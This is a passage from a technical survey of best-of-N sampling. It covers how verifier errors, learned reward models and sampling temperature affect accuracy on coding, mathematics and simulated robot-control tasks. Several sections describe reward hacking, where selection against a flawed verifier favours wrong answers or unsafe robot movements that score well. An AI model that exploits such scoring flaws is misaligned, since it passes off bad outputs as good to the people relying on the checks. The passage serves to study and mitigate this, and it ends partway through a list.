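False positives also became more common as the number of attempts grew, although each attempt was independent of the others. This happened because models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The team modelled this with values for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of problems are easy, and each attempt at one has an 87% chance of being correct. The rest are hard, and each attempt has a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. These values give the following results.

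| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 46.1 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 43.4 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 43.2 |

The share of problems with a correct program never falls as attempts increase. Extra attempts do harm only if returning a wrong program is worse than returning nothing. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, the last column gives the net value, and two attempts are best. In the team's experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models tested. At higher ratios it could be zero, and at lower ratios it varied widely between models.

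*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks, which seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. Both findings can be true if a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to detect. The paper also warns that adding more language models as judges can increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots.

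Graded scores can reduce accuracy even when wrong answers carry no extra cost, because a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies the case where the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The highest score among the wrong answers catches up with the highest among the correct ones at roughly

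N = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μ is an average score, σ is a standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and σc is 1, this gives about 7 candidates for σw = 1.5 but about 3,000 for σw = 1.25. An experiment that stopped at N = 100 could show a clear decline in the first case and none in the second. A curve that has not yet fallen is therefore weak evidence that it never will.

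### Robot control with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on robot control. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model controlled a simulated robot arm that had to move objects while obeying safety rules, such as avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. They tested 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty, running each of the 60 cases ten times.

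At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements, with N equal to 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. A verifier simulated the next five control steps of each sequence and averaged a safety score and a task-progress score. The robot carried out the five steps with the highest average, and then the process repeated. Each attempt at a task lasted up to 200 steps, so it could involve up to 40 best-of-N choices.

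A perfect verifier predicted the movements accurately. The team also created three faulty verifiers. One added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. These faults affected only the scores, not the robot's actual movements. The table compares the results at N = 75 with those of the unsteered model (N = 1).

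| Verifier | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Together, the faulty verifiers gave 47.0% safe completion and 9.1% violations, so using one was slightly better than not steering. But they achieved only about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion and a fifth of its reduction in violations.

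Quality fell in some groups of tasks as N grew. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. A rerun with more attempts gave a similar fall, from 77% to 64%. In one task, handing over a soda can, position errors cut completion from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75, but each figure comes from only ten attempts. The team chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show that large losses are possible but don't establish how common they are.

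The fall in the human-safety group was not clearly over-optimisation, because the average predicted reward also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. This can happen when earlier choices lead the robot into different situations. A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with position errors fits the definition better. As N rose from 30 to 75, the average predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate simulator's score for the same choices fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50 attempts.

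Khattar and colleagues separated two kinds of unsafe choice to find the cause. In the first, the verifier predicted a violation but a high task score outweighed it, which can happen even with a perfect verifier. In the second, the verifier wrongly predicted that a movement was safe. As the number of candidates grew, these missed violations rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

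For position errors, the team reused saved decisions and considered only candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions that the N = 5 count excludes because the verifier predicted no candidate to be safe. Even so, a filter that relies on the verifier's predictions cannot remove violations that the verifier misses.

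The team then divided the scores by their typical spread within a decision and tested soft best-of-N at N = 75, with selection sharpness β set to 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table shows the results they highlighted for each fault.

| Verifier fault | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
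| Arm too weak (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

These gains are uncertain. Each safe-completion rate comes from 600 attempts and has a standard error of about 2 points if the attempts are independent. The real gains are also probably smaller, because choosing the best of four β values on the same attempts favours values that did well by chance. No value of β was best for every fault and both measures, and β = 0.5 lost most of the benefit of steering.

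Changing the weights on safety and task progress gave mixed results. The team fitted new weights for each fault and compared them with the original weights under soft selection. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% on tasks not used for fitting. When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

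## Sampling temperature when answers can be checked exactly

Changing τ changes the pool of candidates, and a learned reward may also make different mistakes on the new pool. With a perfect checker, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, only the change in the pool matters. A batch of k samples then succeeds if at least one is correct. Researchers call the chance of this pass@k. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability s, then

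pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Programs that verify formal proofs are nearly perfect checkers. Unit tests are less reliable, but the coding experiments below treat them as perfect.

### Quality and variety

Raising τ makes the samples more varied but also makes each one more likely to contain mistakes. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, measured both effects on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They drew 128 answers to each of 200 problems from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on preference comparisons. They classed a problem as easy if another model needed at most 4 attempts to solve it, and as hard if it needed more than 64.

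| τ | Easy, 1 sample | Easy, 128 samples | Hard, 1 sample | Hard, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 98.8% | 1.4% | 48.8% |
| 1.1 | 26.4% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 54.1% |
| 1.2 | 15.6% | 92.9% | 0.6% | 21.7% |

At τ = 1.1, single samples were worse in both groups, but 128 samples solved more of the hard problems. At τ = 1.2, the samples were so poor that 128 of them solved fewer problems in both groups. The gain at τ = 1.1 is at most ten problems, so its size is uncertain.

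The hard problems had fewer correct samples at τ = 1.1 than at τ = 1, so the correct ones must have been spread more evenly over the problems. This can raise pass@100 substantially. If two problems have success rates of 0.02 and 0, their average pass@100 is 43%, compared with 63% if both have a success rate of 0.01.

### Why the best temperature depends on k

For a single problem, pass@k increases with s for every k. The τ that gives the highest s is therefore best for one attempt and for a thousand, as Slocum and colleagues point out. Variety among the wrong answers has no value in itself, because two temperatures with the same s have the same pass@k, even if one keeps producing the same wrong answer and the other produces a different one each time. In the experiment above, 30–40% of the final answers among 128 samples were repeats. Independent sampling cannot avoid this waste, but a sampler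 that kept track of its earlier answers could.

In experiments on whole benchmarks, the best τ nevertheless tends to rise with k. An early example is OpenAI's 2021 study of Codex, a model for writing code. Jeong (2026) reports in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that the best τ for one Codex model was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

The two findings are compatible because a benchmark score is an average over problems. Suppose a benchmark has one easy problem and one hard problem. The success rate on the easy problem is 0.9 at low τ and 0.6 at high τ, while the success rate on the hard problem is 0 at low τ and 0.05 at high τ.

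| k | Average pass@k, low τ | Average pass@k, high τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.997 |

The easy problem is always more likely to be solved at low τ, and the hard one at high τ. But with ten attempts, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, so the difference in the average comes mainly from the hard problem, and high τ has the higher average.

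In general, the slope of average pass@k as τ changes is the average over problems of

k (1 − s)^(k−1) × ds/dτ

At k = 10, the factor (1 − s)^(k−1) is 0.91 for a problem with s = 0.01 but 0.002 for one with s = 0.5. The same change in success rate therefore affects pass@k far more on the hard problem. Slocum and colleagues gave this explanation in words, but added that higher temperatures help by making success rates vary more between problems. Jeong objects that more variation, with the same average, lowers pass@k. The example with success rates of 0.02 and 0 illustrates the objection.

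Jeong proves that the best τ never falls as k grows if two conditions hold. The first is that, at every τ, the proportional effect of temperature on a problem's success rate, (ds/dτ)/s, is on average at least as favourable for problems with lower success rates as for those with higher ones. The second is that average pass@k has a single peak in τ for every k. The first condition alone ensures that if a small increase in τ does not reduce average pass@k at one value of k, it does not reduce it at any larger value. To prove this, Jeong writes the slope of average pass@k with respect to τ as a weighted average of the proportional effects, with weights s(1 − s)^(k−1). Each time k increases by one, the weights are multiplied by another factor of 1 − s, which shifts them towards harder problems.

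The condition is plausible given how temperature affects correct answers. If τ applied to whole answers, raising it would increase s exactly when the model's correct answers had lower scores, on average, than its answers overall. The condition therefore roughly means that the model ranks correct answers lower on harder problems. Jeong ran no experiments to test whether real models satisfy it.

The best τ can also fall as the number of attempts, k, grows. In one of Jeong's examples, 80% of problems have a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6τ and the other 20% have 0.7 − 0.6τ, with τ between 0 and 1. The best τ is 1 for a single attempt and 0.72 for three, and as k grows it approaches 0.42, where both groups have the same success rate. At τ = 1, the larger group has a success rate of 0.8 and the smaller group only 0.1. With more attempts, most problems in the larger group would be solved even at a lower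 τ, and lowering τ raises the smaller group's success rate.

### Measured best temperatures

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* They tested four open-weight models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (mathematics) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what characters believe). For each question, they usually drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, up to 4.2. The table gives the best single τ for the first two benchmarks.

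| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500, Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
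| MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Between k = 1 and k = 1,024, the best τ rose in six of these eight cases and was the same at both in the other two. It also rose for all four models on Hi-ToM, where the best values were much higher, ranging from 1.05 to 2.5 at k = 1 and from 1.575 to 3.0 at k = 1,024. Guessing may explain part of this, because each Hi-ToM question has 15 options, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The team also kept only the Hi-ToM questions on which the model did badly in a first round.

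A temperature that suits one attempt can be a poor choice for many. These are Mistral's results on LiveCodeBench:

| τ | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 34.9% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 38.0% | 60.8% |
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 47.4% | 82.2% |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | 27.3% | 58.5% |

Using τ = 0.3 for 256 attempts loses 21 percentage points, while using τ = 0.9 for a single attempt loses only 3. The percentages are calculated over the 359 of 975 questions that Mistral solved at least once in a thousand attempts at some temperature.

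Orly and colleagues found that success rates on individual questions followed one of two patterns. At τ = 0 the model always gives the same answer, so its success rate is either 1 or 0. A rate that starts at 1 falls as τ increases, while one that starts at 0 rises to a single peak and then falls. The team's curve-fitting method allowed only one peak, so the fitted curves are not independent evidence for these patterns. But the team reports that very few questions departed from them, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance.

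### Mixing temperatures

Questions differ in their best τ, which is a reason to sample at several temperatures. Wu and colleagues had proposed spreading the samples evenly over a range. Orly and colleagues compared this with the best possible mix, which they could compute because the average failure rate is a convex function of the number of samples at each temperature. The best mix beat each fixed τ by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of this advantage disappeared when they chose τ separately for each k.

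For Mistral and GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, the best mix was never more than about 0.1 percentage points better than the best single τ, for any reported k up to 512. Both were chosen and scored on the same questions. Spreading the samples evenly did worse. For Mistral at k = 256, it gave 75.9%, compared with 82.2% for the best single τ. An even spread is still a reasonable choice when τ can't be tuned, because some samples will be at a suitable temperature.

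Mixing temperatures adds little because it leaves fewer samples at each one. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, each giving a success rate of 0.02 on its own question and almost 0 on the other, while an intermediate temperature gives 0.015 on both. With 100 samples, splitting them equally between the two best temperatures solves each question 64% of the time, while using the intermediate temperature for all of them solves each 78% of the time. When success rates are low, splitting is better only if each question's best temperature gives more than twice the success rate of the intermediate one. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard problem, mixing helps only at k = 2 and k = 3. At k = 2, one sample at each temperature gives 0.505, barely above the 0.495 for two samples at low τ.

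Another reason is that only some questions affect the choice of τ at a given k. With 100 attempts, a 10% relative increase in a question's success rate adds 3.5 points to pass@100 if the rate starts at 0.01, but only 0.1 points if it starts at 0.0001 and almost nothing if it starts at 0.1. The questions that matter most have success rates near 1/k, and Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar difficulty often share a good temperature. A developer can therefore choose τ for a given k without knowing exactly how hard future questions will be. The team tested this by choosing τ on versions of the benchmark with different proportions of easy and hard questions. Even when the altered distribution was more than 3 nats from the original, about 90% of the choices lost less than 10% of the original performance.

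### Choosing a temperature without labelled answers

Tuning τ normally requires questions with known answers. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) propose TURN, a method that does not need them, in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. TURN uses the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. As τ rises, the average entropy of generated text first grows slowly and then rises sharply. To test whether this jump occurred only because a higher τ flattens the probabilities, the team measured entropy at high τ on text generated by greedy decoding. The entropy stayed low, so the jump came mainly from changes in the text itself. They argue that one bad token makes further bad tokens more likely, until the text degenerates.

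TURN works as follows:

1. Generate sample answers at temperatures 0.1 apart and average the token entropy at each temperature.
2. Take the logarithm of the averages and find the lowest τ at which the curve starts to bend upwards.
3. Use that τ for majority voting, or add 0.1 for best-of-N.

For one model, 40 samples at each temperature were enough for a stable estimate. Du and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, using unit tests as a perfect checker and 128 samples per problem. For 11 of the models, TURN chose a τ whose accuracy was within 2 points of the best. On average, TURN's accuracy was 0.6 points below that of the best τ from a grid search, while a fixed τ of 0.9 was 0.9 points below, a difference of less than half a problem per model. Without the extra 0.1, which the team had set using mathematics problems, TURN was 1.1 points below the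 best, worse than the fixed value.

TURN does not account for k, so it gives the same τ for 2 samples as for 200. Du and colleagues found that the best range changed little beyond 32 samples, so TURN is better suited to large batches. The best τ also depended on training. They suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

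Lowering τ makes likely tokens more likely, but it can make the most likely answer less likely. Suppose an answer starts with token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B only one. The most likely answer is the one that starts with B, with probability 0.4, compared with 0.06 for each answer that starts with A. Lowering τ makes B less likely as the first token, so it also makes this answer less likely.

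Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the ten A answers a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, before renormalising. Setting τ = 0.5 instead squares and renormalises the probabilities at each step, so the first token has weights of 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B before renormalising, and the ten endings stay equally likely.

| Method | All answers starting with A | Each answer starting with A | The answer starting with B |
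|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 60% | 6% | 40% |
| Squaring whole-answer probabilities | 18% | 1.8% | 82% |
| τ = 0.5 | 69% | 6.9% | 31% |
| τ = 0.1 | 98% | 9.8% | 1.7% |

If B leads to the only correct answer, squaring whole-answer probabilities doubles the success rate, while lowering τ to 0.5 reduces it. At τ = 0.1, the originally most likely answer becomes the least likely, whereas sharpening whole-answer probabilities never changes the answers' ranking by probability.

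The difference arises because whole-answer squaring multiplies a token's squared probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all its continuations, while ordinary temperature sampling leaves out this factor. The sum is 1 after B but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 after A. For a real language model, it is infeasible to compute.

Slocum and colleagues instead trained models to approximate a whole-answer temperature. They split the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards varied outputs and one that keeps outputs likely under the original model. On the hard GSM8K problems, models solved 58.3% within 128 attempts at a whole-answer temperature of 1.1, and 54.1% at a token temperature of 1.1. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, token temperature did slightly better at 1.1 (30.6% against 29.2%) but much worse at 1.2 (21.3% against 31.9%).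 When both methods used min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are very unlikely compared with the top one, token temperature did best on the hard GSM8K problems and whole-answer temperature did best on the hard MATH problems.

### The tilted temperature theorem

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, look for the distribution of answers that maximises pass@k for a given prompt under two constraints. The average entropy per token must stay above a floor, which keeps the samples varied. The base model's average negative log-probability for the chosen tokens must stay below a ceiling, which keeps them plausible. The theorem also assumes that answers have a fixed length and that the base model gives every token at least some minimum probability. The solution is

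q(y) = p(y)^a × exp(b U(y)) / Z

As before, p is the base model and Z is the normalising constant. U(y) is the checker's score, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constraints determine a and b. When a = 1, this is the tilted distribution with U as the reward and b as the selection sharpness. As b approaches 0, it becomes the base model's distribution at a whole-answer temperature of 1/a.

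In the paper, the best temperature rises with k because of an added rule that raises the entropy floor as k grows. The theorem alone does not explain the rise. Pass@k always increases with the success rate of a single sample, so the solution is the same for every k if the constraints stay the same. For a single prompt with a perfect checker, pass@k gives no reason for such a floor, since a model that always returned one correct answer would score 100%. The paper justifies the floor as a safeguard against loss of variety and against exploiting an imperfect checker.

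Exact sampling from q is also infeasible, but the paper shows that the checker's verdict is unnecessary if it is an increasing linear function of the answer's average log-probability per token. The best distribution is then proportional to p(y)^a, and ordinary temperature sampling comes close to it if the continuations of different tokens have similar sums. But a verdict of 0 or 1 can be exactly linear only if this average also takes only two values.

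The paper therefore allows errors of up to ε in the linear relationship and proves that ignoring them lowers single-sample success by at most 2ε. If a correct and a wrong answer have the same average log-probability, any line must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The bound is then at least 1, which is uninformative because a success probability can't fall by more than 1.

Papagiannis and colleagues tested two practical methods on programming problems, with three models, two benchmarks and k of 5, 10 and 15. The first sets the temperature from the entropy floor and performed about as well as a fixed τ from a grid search. The second trains a small predictor of success and looks a few tokens ahead at uncertain points. It scored best in 16 of 18 comparisons, with its largest gains on MBPP, where it raised one model's pass@5 from 36.7% to 54.5%. Many of the other gains were small compared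 with the variation between runs, which used only 64 test problems. The comparison may favour the second method at k = 10 and 15, because the team chose the fixed τ for pass@5 and did not retune it.

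## Sampling temperature when a learned reward picks the answer

A learned reward model, unlike a perfect checker, can give a wrong candidate the highest score. A higher τ increases this risk because it produces more candidates unlike the pairs the reward model was trained on, and some of these may score far above their real quality. The best τ for a learned reward can therefore be lower than the best τ for pass@k.

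### A worked illustration

Suppose right answers outscore ordinary wrong ones, but a few wrong answers, called exploiting answers here, outscore every right one. Let r be the share of right answers among the base model's outputs and e the share of exploiting ones. Best-of-N then succeeds when the pool holds at least one right answer and no exploiting answer:

success = (1 − e)^N − (1 − e − r)^N

The first term is the chance of drawing no answer that exploits the reward, and the second subtracts the chance of drawing neither an exploiting answer nor a right one. In an invented example, 5% of answers are right and 0.1% exploit the reward at low τ, while 10% are right and 1% exploit it at high τ.

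| N | Learned reward, low τ | Learned reward, high τ | Perfect checker, low τ | Perfect checker, high τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 27 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a perfect checker, high τ gives better results at every number of candidates N. With the learned reward, high τ is better up to N = 26 and low τ is better from N = 27. Success with the learned reward peaks at 0.73 with N = 23 at high τ, and at 0.91 with N = 77 at low τ, so a developer who tunes one setting while holding the other fixed can miss the best combination.

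When N is small, success is close to N × r, so it depends mostly on r, the share of right answers. When N is large, success is close to (1 − e)^N, which depends only on e, the share of exploiting answers. The height of the peak depends almost entirely on the ratio r/e, which is 50 at low τ and 10 at high τ. If raising τ had doubled both r and e, the peak would have been nearly the same height and reached with half as many candidates. Raising τ lowers the peak only if it increases e by a larger factor than r.

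Real scores separate answers less neatly, but small changes in their spread can have a similar effect. In the normal-distribution model of *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, modestly widening the spread of wrong answers' scores means that the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one after about 7 candidates instead of 3,000. If a higher τ widened the spread by that much, a safe N would become harmful. The paper scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the wider spread. The paper did not vary τ, so it is unknown how much temperature changes the spread.

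### Rarer right answers

A higher τ can also reduce accuracy even if the reward model's error rate stays the same. If right answers become rarer, a larger share of the candidates that the reward model accepts are wrong.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much verifier errors reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Single answers were right 20.9% of the time. Choosing from 32 answers with a perfect verifier raised this to 77.2%. Accuracy was 53.1% when 10% of the verdicts were flipped at random, and 28.7% when 30% were flipped. A verifier that looked only at an answer's format gave 21.3%, hardly better than no selection.

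The experiment did not vary τ, but a simple calculation can illustrate its effect. Suppose a verifier misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones at any temperature, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers. If raising τ cuts the share of right candidates from 20% to 10%, the share of accepted answers that are right falls 19 points, from 69% to 50%. With a perfect verifier and 32 candidates, the same change lowers the success rate by only 3 points, from 99.9% to 96.6%.

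Accuracy in this example levels off as N grows, as it does with imperfect unit tests. If accuracy falls as N grows at a fixed τ, there must be another cause, such as wrong answers that outscore right ones.

### Varying N and τ together

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) looked for such a fall in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. They used Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models to answer competition problems from the MATH benchmark. For each combination of N and τ, they compared pass@N with the accuracy of best-of-N under a learned verifier. The smaller model's verifier was another 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on data from the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict the probability that an answer was correct.

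With perfect selection, accuracy rose with N at every τ, and the best τ rose with N. The curves closely followed

pass@N = exp(a × N^b)

where a and b depend on τ.

The learned verifier reversed much of this pattern, and lower temperatures generally gave better accuracy. At very low τ, accuracy improved as N grew, but at higher τ it fell at large N, and fell faster as τ increased. The best results came at moderate values of N.

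At τ = 1, the smaller model in the same paper was right in 22% of single attempts. The verifier's choice from 32 answers was right 26.8% of the time, though 60.0% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 32. Using the verifier therefore raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, out of a possible 38.

Chow and colleagues attribute the losses to verifier error. They argue that sampling at a higher temperature produces more bad answers, and that the verifier sometimes gives one of these the highest score. The drop in accuracy as N grows is good evidence of verifier error, because at a fixed τ the candidates come from the same distribution whatever N is, and pass@N kept rising. The advantage of low τ is weaker evidence, since it could also arise because correct answers are rarer at high τ. Accuracy falls more steeply at high τ, which suggests that wrong answers with very high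 scores also become more common there, but this is an inference from the accuracy curves.

The combination of N and τ that gave the highest accuracy differed between problems. Accuracy on easy problems was highest at low τ, where almost any N worked because the candidates are nearly identical. Hard problems more often needed a high τ and a large N. This fits with the average result, because if a model never solves a problem at low τ, choosing reliably among its wrong answers doesn't help. The finding is hard to use, though, because developers seldom know in advance how hard a problem is.

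The best N changed smoothly with τ. A power law plus a linear term, fitted to the best N at some temperatures, predicted the best N at others. Using the predicted N instead of the true best N lowered accuracy by less than 0.001 points. A developer could therefore measure the best N at a few temperatures and interpolate, at least for one model, verifier and type of problem.

The 9-billion-parameter model, with a verifier of the same size, was more accurate and showed less over-optimisation. Since the model and the verifier were both larger, the comparison does not show whether better candidates or a better verifier caused the improvement.

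The team also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning to do well under best-of-32 with this verifier at τ = 1. The trained model beat the original at τ = 0.1, 1 and 1.5, and lost less accuracy at high τ. The team suggests that it had adapted to the verifier's weaknesses. Its accuracy under best-of-32 rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. However, its accuracy on single attempts also rose about 4 points, from 22% to 26%, so better individual answers alone could account for most of the best-of-32 gain. Both models still did best at low temperatures.

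### Later tests with other models

These were small models from 2024, with a verifier of the same size. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on MATH problems, sampling answers from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B and selecting among them with published reward models. As τ rose, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily for both language models. The accuracy of majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, stayed stable until τ was high, above about 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B, and so did the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Since the candidates were still good enough at moderate temperatures, most of the early loss in best-of-N accuracy came from the reward model's choices.

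To find the cause, Li and colleagues took the highest-reward wrong answer to each problem and counted how many of the samples gave the same final answer. In most cases, fewer than five did. They suggest that reward models learn from a narrow set of answer pairs and misjudge answers that rarely appear. They also found that wrong answers became more varied as τ rose, which would produce more of these rare errors.

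A reward model favours rare wrong answers if they get the top score more often than their share of the wrong candidates would predict. Counting how often the top-scoring wrong answer is rare does not show this, because when wrong answers are scattered over many different results, the top-scoring one will usually be rare even if the model treats rare and common errors alike.

A comparison in the same paper partly tests whether rare answers with inflated scores are the main problem. If they are, adding up the rewards of all candidates that reach the same final answer should help, because a rare answer has few rewards to add. With 32 candidates at τ = 0.7, this weighted vote beat best-of-N in 5 of 12 combinations of language model, reward model and benchmark, did worse in 4 and tied in 3. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama3.1-8B on MATH, and the largest loss was 2 points. Overrated rare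 answers may therefore account for a large loss with some pairs of models and little loss with others.

Rare answers can also be right. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) tried to predict the benefit of extra samples from features such as how often the answers agree. Some of its largest prediction errors came at τ = 0.7 and 1, where few samples agreed but the reward model could still pick a rare correct answer. A rule that always discounts unusual answers would lose these successes, which are the main reason to sample at a high temperature.

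In one experiment in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), changing the τ used to generate answers made no significant difference to accuracy after selection. The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than those above, to generate 20 answers to each MATH problem, and prompted a model to judge repeatedly whether each answer was correct. The worked illustration suggests one explanation. If exploiting answers make up 0.1% of the pool at low τ and 0.5% at high τ, a pool of 20 contains at least one about 2% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The loss would be small at most with 20 candidates, but large with 500.

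Code generation can tolerate higher temperatures when execution helps to select the program. *DOCE* (2024) generated 50 programs per problem with CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. Under perfect selection, the best τ was between 1.6 and 1.8 on two sets of basic problems, and between 1.2 and 1.4 on harder competition problems. When the system filtered the programs before ranking them, accuracy came close to that of perfect selection. These temperatures are not directly comparable with the others because the experiment also used nucleus sampling. At each step, this method kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, which removed some of the strangest text.

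The experiments support tuning τ with the same selector that will pick the final answer. A value tuned for pass@k can be too high for a weak reward model, but a good filter or a strong judge may recover most of the benefit of a varied pool of answers.

### Reweighting unusual answers

Lowering τ reduces the number of unusual candidates. Another approach is to leave the pool alone and make unusual candidates harder to select. Wang and colleagues propose a tempered and tilted distribution:

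q(y) = p(y)^α × exp(β r(y)) / Z

This is the tilted distribution with the base model's probability raised to the power α. It is also the best solution to the KL-penalised problem when the reward includes an extra term. The quantity to maximise is then

average of [β r(y) + (α − 1) log p(y)] under q − KL(q‖p)

With α above 1, the extra term favours answers that the base model considers likely. With α below 1, it favours unlikely ones.

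The exponent α acts as an inverse temperature on whole answers. At α = 0 the base model's probabilities have no influence, and as α approaches infinity the base model's most likely answer takes all the probability. A negative α favours the base model's least likely answers. Wang and colleagues also allow a negative β, which reverses a reward that is wrong more often than chance.

In practice the method extends soft best-of-N, selecting one of the base model's candidates with probability proportional to

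exp((α − 1) log p(y) + β r(y))

The exponent contains α − 1 instead of α because the candidates already come from p.

Suppose there are two candidate answers and β = 2. Answer A has a log-probability of −20 and a reward of 1. Answer B is much less likely, with a log-probability of −26, but has a reward of 2.

| α | Chance of selecting A | Chance of selecting B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
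| 1.5 | 73% | 27% |

At α = 1.5, B's extra point of reward no longer makes up for its low probability. This helps if the reward model tends to overrate unusual text, but hurts if B is a rare correct answer.

The method reweights the candidates rather than sampling them at a higher temperature. Setting α = 0.5 corresponds to a whole-answer temperature of 2, but the method can only select answers that the base model has generated. To add new kinds of answer to the pool, a developer must raise τ or draw more candidates.

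### Calibrating the weights

The right α and β depend on how reliable the two models are. Wang and colleagues estimate them from a small set of problems with known answers:

1. Draw candidates for each problem from the base model.
2. Record each candidate's log-probability, proxy reward and true reward.
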